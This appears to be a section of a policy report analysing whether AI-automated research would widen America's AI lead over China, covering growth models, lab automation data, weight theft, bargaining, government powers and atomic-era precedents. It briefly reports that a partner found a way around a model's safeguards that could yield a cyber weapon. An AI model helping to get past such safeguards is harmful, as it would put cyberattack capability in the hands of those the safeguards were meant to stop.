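Many American methods reach China within months, so the United States stays ahead only if its laboratories find new ones as fast as the old ones leak. AI may help them by taking over part of the research. Anthropic expects AI-driven research to turn the American advantage in compute into better algorithms and then, as it wrote in its May paper, into "a durable lead in AI itself". That is right only if AI-driven research accelerates and the acceleration lengthens the lead, which it might not do.

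### The growth condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given number of chips, and let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much growth increases with extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles growth. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Growth is steady when the numerator and denominator of the fraction rise at the same pace, and each doubling of R then brings λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r.

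While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate A^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up as A rises if r is above 1, with each doubling coming sooner than the last, and slows if r is below 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, and the sixth takes three months. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total, though in practice some resource would run out first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and the sixth takes 14 months.

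This assumes that chips are needed only to run AI researchers, but the researchers also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Suppose AI researchers account for a share s of research effort, experiments account for the rest, and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling A then multiplies R by 2^s instead of 2, and growth accelerates only if r × s > 1. If s is one half, r has to be above 2. With r at 1.25, growth now slows instead of speeding up, and each doubling of A takes 23 percent longer than the last.

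If extra thinking can't replace experiments at all, s falls towards zero as more AI researchers wait for the same chips. Two of the paper's authors had earlier tried to measure how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

Companies also add compute as their models improve, because better models bring in revenue they can spend on more chips. This second feedback loop probably favours the United States, because American companies can spend their revenue on Nvidia's best chips, which Chinese companies mostly can't buy.

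People often call all of this recursive self-improvement. According to a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, some people use the phrase for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth. The note instead asks whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue without more people or chips.

### What acceleration does to a lead

Suppose two countries have the same chips and their AI improves according to the same equation, but one started six months earlier. The follower's AI researchers are worse today, but in six months they will be as good as the leader's are now, and the follower's AI will then improve as fast as the leader's is improving now. The follower therefore repeats the leader's path six months late, so compounding returns alone don't change the lead in months, whether growth is slow or explosive.

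The capability gap behaves very differently. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes about 15 months to cross the first half of the capability scale and three months to cross the second. By the end of this takeoff, a given amount of compute does research ten times as fast as at the start. The table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows the gap between the leader and a follower that stays exactly six months behind.

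| Months into the takeoff | Leader's capability | Gap to a follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.71 |

The gap grows twelvefold while the lead doesn't change. To keep the gap at 0.06, a follower would have to be less than a week behind by the end. The follower in Gan's model gets most of its progress from diffusion. If we run the equations forward, this follower finishes about five months behind, with a gap of about 0.65.

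Growth in compute drives this acceleration about as much as AI's help with research does. At its initial speed, the leader would need 81 months to cross the whole scale. With AI's help but a fixed stock of chips, it would need about 32 months. With a growing stock of chips but no help from AI, it would need about 30. With both, the takeoff lasts 18 months. So holding compute fixed adds more than a year, even in a scenario that assumes strong feedback.

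A larger stock of chips lengthens the lead, but a head start doesn't. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with a sixth of the leader's compute does research about 41 percent as fast at the same level of capability. If both countries started the takeoff together and doubled their compute every six months, the follower would need about 12 months to make the progress the leader makes in the first six. The leader would gain about six months over that stretch if nothing leaked.

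Anthropic is right that more compute can produce a longer lead, and that AI-driven research makes the resulting gap in capability much wider. But so far, diffusion and the skill of Chinese developers have made up for most of the American advantage in chips.

### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that tracks how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at level 3 or above. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

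According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from its own Slack messages and other internal documents, so these figures are self-reported. The index also measures shares of work, which may differ a lot from shares of progress. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still choose the most important ideas, Claude may contribute much less than a quarter of the progress.

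OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth paying for, but the chart measures only spending and doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

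Estimates of the speed-up from AI vary widely and mostly come from the people who use the tools. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold in spring 2026, but they consider this very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. A 2025 study they also cite found that AI made software engineers less productive, so people may be poor judges of their own gains.

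The best outside measurement is METR's study of Anthropic. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and had access to information about training, compute and the results of unreleased models. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. They concluded that faster growth in compute didn't explain the speedup and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

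METR's study still relies on Anthropic. The company removed most of what METR considered its most useful supporting evidence, saying it could help competitors, and METR admits that readers have to trust its judgment more than usual. METR also warns that its index counts tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that nearly all evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

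On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was about six points behind in both January and April 2026. If Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace, and other American laboratories have done something similar, Chinese developers must also have sped up to keep pace. The steady gap fits the fixed-lag pattern better than a leader pulling away, although a few months of data aren't enough to be sure.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

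A laboratory that doubles its speed with new tools will stay twice as fast, but it will speed up further only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues test for this with Epoch AI's index. They put the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have been tripling each year. They also estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to a model's score.

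Whether the condition holds then depends on how much more research a laboratory gets done for each point its models gain. The paper puts the threshold at about 15 percent per point. If efficiency triples and the models gain seven points, research effort at that rate rises nearly threefold, which is about what it takes to triple efficiency again.

To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI did not speed up research at the start and quadrupled its speed by the end, research sped up by about 9 percent per point. Even on that generous estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, since reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold speed-up over those 16 points. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, Diario Popular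 reports. But those were the highest answers, and a model newer than Opus 4.8 has gained more points, so the threshold would require a larger speed-up.

The true figure may be well below 9 percent, because research also needs compute. If researchers' work accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, making researchers four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The 1.6-fold gain is close to the 1.7-fold gain that METR's figures imply, although the two measure slightly different things.

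The threshold is uncertain, though. One estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below 9 percent. But research effort has probably been growing faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and think the gain per point is rising. A model that can run an experiment from start to finish helps researchers much more than one that completes their lines of code.

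Acceleration may also come in temporary bursts. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much compute, but improving the same process further saves almost nothing. The agents can speed up progress again only if they learn to improve the other process.

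People also limit how much AI can speed up research. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, so even an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only a fifth. Employees can run several sessions at once, and by August the agents they directed were working six times as many hours as they were. But directing agents takes attention, and the share of sessions spent on setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. The Decoder reports that human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

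Full automation would remove that limit, so it matters a great deal whether AI reaches level 5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a system that designs and develops its own successor is "not inevitable" but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. According to the METR note, the evidence for any of the bottlenecks isn't overwhelming enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

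A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. Such a lead would help a lot with cyberattacks and much less with manufacturing or running an army.

### A rival with the newest model

Some people doubt that compounding returns would protect the leader at all. Suppose an American company uses its first model to build a second, and the second to build a third. A Chinese company that gets access to the third model can use it to build a fourth, without having paid for the research behind the earlier ones. Compounding then helps whoever can use the newest model, and the American company gains no extra advantage from having built it.

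This objection is strong in Gan's scenario. At the end of the takeoff, a follower six months behind has models that make its research about twice as fast as it was at the start. The leader's newest model makes research ten times as fast. If the follower could rent that model, it would do research about five times as fast as it could with its own. It would still have fewer chips and have to rediscover what the leader already knows, but the leader's better tools would widen the gap much less.

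The leader can use its best model for its own research before selling it, and release a weaker or older one in the meantime. This already happens to some extent. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, and Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending on agents jumped in late July because staff had just gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September.

A four-month delay helps the leader more as progress speeds up. At the start of Gan's takeoff, research with a four-month-old model is only about 9 percent slower than with the newest one, but by the end it is about 74 percent slower. By then, the follower can rent a model that makes its research 2.6 times as fast as at the start, only modestly better than the twofold speedup from its own model. The reply is therefore weakest today, but it would be strongest late in the takeoff, when the leader most needs it.

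The leader can also limit how much anyone uses the model. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and a rival doing research on that scale would be easy to notice. The rival could spread the work over many accounts, as Anthropic says distillers have done, but it would need to use the model far more than most distillers do.

But a company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales that would have paid for chips, so it slows the second feedback loop to protect the first. Withholding also works only if other American companies withhold models of the same quality, because otherwise the follower can buy from one of them.

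Withholding also does nothing to stop theft. Suppose China has a sixth of the leader's compute and steals the newest weights 15 months into Gan's takeoff. It immediately matches the leader's level of 0.49. Three months later, the leader reaches 1 and China reaches about 0.64, even if nothing else leaks. The theft cuts the final gap from 0.71 to 0.36 and the lead from six months to under two. If China steals the weights again at month 17, it finishes at about 0.83.

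So the thief doesn't overtake the leader, because it has fewer chips for running the stolen AI researchers and for experiments. But it trails by two months or less when the leader had expected to be six months ahead, and a leader that planned to use those months for safety work would have to rush. Internal use also makes theft more attractive, because China can't rent a model that is kept internal. A laboratory that relies on the internal-first reply needs security good enough to stop a capable state, which RAND thought companies couldn't achieve without government help.

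The objection is strongest against a leader with poor security and only slightly more compute than its rival, and weakest against one that guards its weights, uses its best models at home and has several times as many chips. The United States has the chips but meets the other two conditions only in part.

### The price of a deal

Strong compounding makes a lead more valuable to its holder, more frightening to the rival, and harder to buy. Suppose control of advanced AI is worth 100 if research speeds up only a little and 1,000 if it accelerates strongly. In the first case, a leader with a 60 percent chance of winning the race would stop for something worth 60. If strong acceleration also raises its chance to 80 percent, it would want something worth 800. An offer of money, minerals or market access worth 70 would be enough in the first case and far too little in the second. Only a share of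 control grows in value along with the prize, so a follower that wants the leader to stop would have to let it keep most of the control. The leader's break-even share is 60 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second.

Strong compounding also gives the follower more reason to take drastic action, such as sabotaging the leader's data centres. Suppose sabotage would do the follower 100 units of harm but raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If those 20 points are worth 20 units without strong compounding and 200 with it, sabotage is worthwhile only when compounding is strong.

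A leader that expects sabotage should value its lead at about 600 rather than 800, because sabotage would cut its chance of winning to 60 percent. The follower's chance of winning would then be worth 400, but the sabotage would use up 100, leaving it with 300. Both would therefore prefer any agreement that gives the leader between 60 and 70 percent of control. Without the threat, the leader would insist on 80 percent and the follower on at least 20, so neither would gain by agreeing. As in the earlier examples, the danger of the race makes a deal possible, but only if the leader believes the threat.

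Both governments would have to judge how strong the compounding is before they could agree on terms, and the public evidence is mostly what American companies choose to publish. If those companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside sees them, Beijing will know even less about the size of the lead. It might assume the lead is large and prepare to steal or sabotage the models, or assume it is small and refuse terms it would otherwise accept.

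## Whether a lead held by private firms belongs to the state

A state can bargain only with what it is able to hold back or hand over. The American lead in AI consists mostly of models, unpublished methods, data centres and experienced staff, and private companies own or employ nearly all of these. Whether the lead also belongs to the United States depends on which of three tests we apply:

- Location: the best company works in the country and under its laws.
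- First use: the government can use the company's technology before rival governments can.
- Disposal: the government can keep the technology from a rival, or give it to one.

The United States passes the location test, because American companies have built every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023. The answer is less clear for first use and disposal, since both depend on what the federal government can make a company do.

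### Turnover among the companies

The lead among companies changes much faster than the lead between countries. Epoch AI found that the top position on its index changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Some of these changes of model left the same company in front. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, followed by o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. In two of those four changes OpenAI replaced its own model, and Google led for only 16 days. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic went two years without the top score until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point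 is less than a month of progress. The best Chinese model in April was about six points behind.

Suppose the second-best American company is seven weeks behind the best, and China is six months behind the best. If the best company closed tomorrow, the American lead would fall to about four and a half months. The United States would keep leading until China overtook every American company, so the national lead is safer than any one company's. But a government can't bargain with one company's lead, because the best American model might be OpenAI's in March and Google's in May. A promise to share the best model with China would have to bind all the leading companies from the start.

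### What competition does to the lead

Competition probably helps explain why the United States leads, because each company spends heavily to keep up with the others. It also makes AI development more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies that race with three that follow a common rule. The racing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while those under the common rule take 69 months with a 4.1 percent chance. A company that speeds up improves its own odds of winning the market but counts only part of the danger it adds, so each goes faster than is best for the three together.

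However, Gan took the 18 months as an input from the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the competition so that the racing companies would choose that speed. The paper therefore doesn't show that competition speeds up AI by this much in practice.

The common rule is also very strict. Gan's formula implies that a company taking 69 months would spend about 0.06 percent of its compute on capability research. In Gan's simulation of the two countries, the follower eventually overtakes a leader that spends less than roughly 0.9 percent. The pace that suits the American companies best would therefore give China the lead, unless China slowed down too.

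Competition also makes knowledge leak sooner. A company earns nothing from a model it keeps to itself, but once it sells access, rivals can distil the model. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, more than twice as long as the median top model stays on top. Few companies will do that often. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

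If the American companies pooled their knowledge, the national lead would grow at least once. Stafford and Trager note in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader and follower who share discoveries avoid duplicating research, and companies could do the same. Suppose each of three companies has private methods that make its compute 1.3 times as effective, and that the methods don't overlap. Pooling them would make each company's compute 1.3³ ≈ 2.2 times as effective, or about 1.7 times its current effectiveness. That gain equals nearly three months of progress if effective capability grows tenfold a year, and about half as much if it grows a hundredfold. The methods probably overlap a good deal, so the actual gain would be smaller.

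Pooling might slow the companies down afterwards. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every finding settle at the same slow pace, because none of them can get ahead. A pool would also let a spy who got into one company steal the secrets of all three.

### The government's powers over the companies

Washington has several powers over these companies, and most of them work better for blocking a company's actions than for making it hand something over. The table gives a rough judgment of each power.

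| Power | Stop a company from supplying a model | Get the model for the government | Give the model to a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes, within hours, on disputed legal grounds | No | No, only permit the company to sell |
| Contracts | No, but it can threaten to stop buying | Yes, on terms the company accepts | Only if the contract allows it |
| Emergency production powers | Doubtful | Perhaps, for products the company already makes | No |
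| Classification | Yes, for work the government owns, funds or controls | No | Only what the government already holds |
| Nationalisation | Yes | Yes, if it pays | Yes |

The government first used export controls against particular models on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

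David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic complied with the government's directive, but replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits model weights best, but someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the order cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but covered foreigners of every nationality. In 2016 the Commerce Department itself wrote that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged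 the department's reading. An order limited to weights would be easier to defend, but it would mainly shut out the companies' foreign researchers, whom they need to stay ahead.

The June order showed that the government can keep a model from the rest of the world, but only by keeping it from Americans too. The order may not have kept Fable 5's abilities from China. If American agencies are right that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, it did so even though Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half of the five weeks between the two releases.

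Contracts let the government use a model, but on the company's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over military use, because Anthropic feared that its models could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule.

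ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ruled that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in defence work. That may cost Anthropic money, but it doesn't give the armed forces a model they can use as they like. Competition reduces the Pentagon's loss, since it can turn to another company that is probably only weeks behind. If every leading company refused the same use, the Pentagon would need a stronger power than the right to exclude a supplier.

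The government's head start over other users is also short. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June encourages but doesn't require companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. The government would get each model up to 30 days before the company shares it with other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A month could be enough to repair important software, but it's a small part of a lead of four to eight months. The head start isn't always exclusive either. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, it had both the American government and the British government's AI institute test the model's safeguards.

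The companies also hold models they haven't released. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their strongest internal models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule. The United States may therefore have stronger models than the public rankings show, but the June order doesn't oblige the companies to let the government use them.

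The voluntary accord of 29 September did little to change this. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed at the White House to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. It also doesn't transfer any technology to the government.

An emergency would give Washington more room. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew from time to time, lets a president make companies put government orders ahead of private ones. It suits products that a company already sells, such as access to a model. Whether it could force a company to hand over weights or remove safeguards is much less certain. Classification has a different limit. The general rules cover information that the government owns, controls or pays for, so officials can't simply stamp a private company's training method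 secret. (Nuclear weapons information is an exception with its own statute.)

Nationalisation would meet both the first-use and disposal tests, but a president probably couldn't do it alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had needed authority from Congress to seize the steel mills during the Korean War. Nationalising AI is also disputed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a dangerous technology can't stay in the hands of oligarchs, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes calls for state control as a recurring reaction to new technologies.

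Trump has discussed a smaller step, in which the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Asked about it, he told TIME "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is Intel, where the government bought about 9.9 percent of the shares without getting a board seat. OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent stake. A stake like that would give the government a share of the profits but no right to see a training method, let alone pass one to China.

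### Promising a rival what someone else owns

Washington could promise China to let American companies sell it their technology, to hold those companies back, or to make sure China gets the technology. The first promise is the easiest to make, because the government already decides who may export chips. But permission only helps China if the company wants to sell. Nvidia does, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep American technology away from China, so a permit for Anthropic might change nothing.

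Restraining the companies requires a law, and some of them have asked for one. On 30 November Amodei called for the government to be able to block training runs and releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan. Sacks called his plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford to comply with rules that start-ups can't. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no such law. If it did, the United States could promise to limit its own AI without owning any of it. Until then, China would have to rely on voluntary pledges and a disputed reading of export law.

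Delivery is the hardest, because the government would first have to obtain the technology. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had given to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government may therefore owe a company compensation if it gives away the company's training methods. Congress would have to provide the money, and a court might have to set the amount.

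Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost the federal government about $3.4 trillion, roughly half of what it spends in a year, and Google would still be privately owned. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic is preparing a share sale at close to $2 trillion. The government would also take over Anthropic's reported commitments to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure.

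A licence for an older model would be much cheaper, because a model earns less once its maker has replaced it and a company with few sales in China has few to lose there. The company would lose more if Chinese companies used the model to sell cheap services elsewhere, so the price would depend on whether China accepted limits on where it could use the model.

Compensation matters because a deal can be good for the country and bad for the companies. Suppose an agreement would make the United States as a whole better off by 8, but the companies would lose 15. Everyone else then gains 23, enough to compensate the companies in full and still keep 8. If the government can't compensate them, the companies have the motive and the money to lobby against the deal.

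The companies' consent would also make it easier to share training methods. Weights can be copied as a file, but a training method often depends on staff who know which details matter, and the government can't easily make them explain it well. In Stafford and Trager's numerical case, the deal fails if more than about 6 percent of the promised discoveries never arrive. If three companies made equal numbers of discoveries and one refused to share, a third of the discoveries would be missing, unless the other two companies had made the same ones.

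### The same tests in China

China's best companies operate in China under Chinese law, but they trail American companies, so for now China leads every country except the United States. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, Beijing gains little from first use, because it is ahead of the American government only between the end of training and publication. After that, anyone can download the model, so China can't withhold or sell it.

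Beijing can stop the next release, though, and it has acted abruptly against a private company before. In November 2020 it halted the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. But it hasn't tried to run AI as a single national project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state-led attempt at human-level AI would need.

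China therefore has more to offer in a bargain through restraint than through technology. It could promise that its companies will stop publishing or training the most dangerous models, and it could probably enforce that promise faster than Washington could enforce a similar one on American companies. The promise would cover only future models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

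Open publication also affects what the United States could safely share. If Washington gave Beijing a training method and a Chinese company used it in an open-weight model, people everywhere would benefit, including groups neither government trusts. An American negotiator would want China to stop such releases before the United States shared anything.

### A fiction or a real asset

Some evidence suggests that the lead belongs to the companies and not to the nation. The companies decide what to build and when to release it, and the Pentagon has removed one of the best American models from its own systems. The companies also have reasons to present their lead as the nation's. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded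 that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

But Washington can deny a company's technology to China without owning the company. It controls the export of chips whoever owns them, and the companies can't quickly move data centres abroad. In June it took two of the world's strongest models off the market with a letter. It would probably get wider powers in a war, when Congress and the courts tend to give presidents more freedom. The companies' location in the US and control over chips may well be enough for a government that wants to keep the lead to itself, though neither stops all theft or distillation.

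The U.S. government could not share more than chips on its own. If China asked for training methods or a vote over development, Washington would have to negotiate with Congress and several competing companies before it could deliver either. Those negotiations would take months, and by then a different company might have the best model.

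## What the atomic monopoly, INTELSAT and the Non-Proliferation Treaty show

American governments have weighed sharing a technological lead before. After 1945, while it alone had the atomic bomb, the United States considered putting the bomb under international control. In the 1960s it led in communications satellites and shared them through INTELSAT, an organisation that grew to more than 60 governments and telecommunications companies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states with nuclear weapons share civil nuclear technology with states that promise not to build weapons.

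| | Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | INTELSAT, 1964–1973 | NPT, from 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long people expected the lead to last | 4 to 20 years | No figure, but too large for the Soviet network to match | President Kennedy feared many new nuclear states within a decade |
| How long it lasted | 4 years | 6 years to the first Soviet satellite, longer in quality | Nine of about 40 capable states have weapons |
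| What the leader offered | International control, with the bombs given up last | Ownership, votes and training, but no launchers | Civil nuclear technology |
| What it obtained | A UN commission, but no agreement | One global network on largely American terms | Promises not to build weapons |

### How long the atomic monopoly lasted

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. Most American forecasters had expected the US lead to last longer.

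| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science administrators | September 1944 | 1947 or 1948 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | Spring 1945 | 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
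| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | About 4 years too late |

The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* contrasts Bush and Conant's forecast of "three or four years" for a Soviet bomb with Groves's forecast of twenty. Bush and Conant were almost exactly right if we count from the first American bomb instead of from their memo. Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone else in the table, but his forecast was the worst. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer forecasts. Physicists thought the main obstacle was the science and knew that Soviet scientists could overcome it. Groves thought it was industrial and doubted that the Soviet Union could build the factories.

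Groves also knew that the Soviets could buy little uranium. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. Shortages of uranium and industrial capacity slowed the Soviet project more than anything else. But Stalin could take factories from Eastern Europe, search Central Asia for ore and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a poor population.

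The 97 percent figure was also based on what existing mines produced, so it was a poor guide to how much ore was still in the ground. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that American intelligence didn't know about. Soviet ore was good enough to use, though it often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, compared with 50 percent or more in the best ore under American control.

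American analysts had evidence that they were underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year, and calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only be for extracting uranium metal. The shipments were enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. This didn't fit the analysts' estimate of Soviet ore, which relied on prewar geological surveys, but they kept the estimate. As Steury puts it, the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate". The CIA last repeated its forecast of a first Soviet bomb in mid-1953 five days before the Soviets tested one.

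Afterwards the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That was roughly true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, mid-1950, but not of the date it had called most probable. Gordin points out that forecasters also meant different things by "having a bomb", such as a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying "five years" in 1949.

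Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project shortened the lead, though it's hard to say by how much. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for them. Steury lists espionage among several advantages the CIA ignored, along with published American information, captured German scientists, and the knowledge that a bomb could work. Stolen designs could save the Soviets time on the physics and engineering, but they still had to get uranium and build the factories. If spying saved one or two years, the lead would otherwise have lasted five or six years, which is close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected.

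The next American lead, which began with a hydrogen bomb test in November 1952, was shorter. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* dates the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon to August 1953, nine months later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 1955, three years after the American one. The earlier date counts a less powerful design that the Soviets tested first.

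### Stimson's case for approaching Moscow

In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, suggested using the American head start to win more freedom for Soviet citizens before sharing anything. By September he had decided that such a demand would cause resentment in Moscow and make an agreement less likely. Amodei's coalition would make a similar demand, since China could join only by changing how it governs.

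Stimson wrote in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) that whether the Soviets got the bomb in four years or 20 mattered much less than whether they would then be willing partners. He warned that if the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Moscow would trust it less and work harder on a bomb of its own. Under the wasting-asset argument, a leader should trade early because its offer loses value over time. Stimson thought the rival's willingness to cooperate would decline too.

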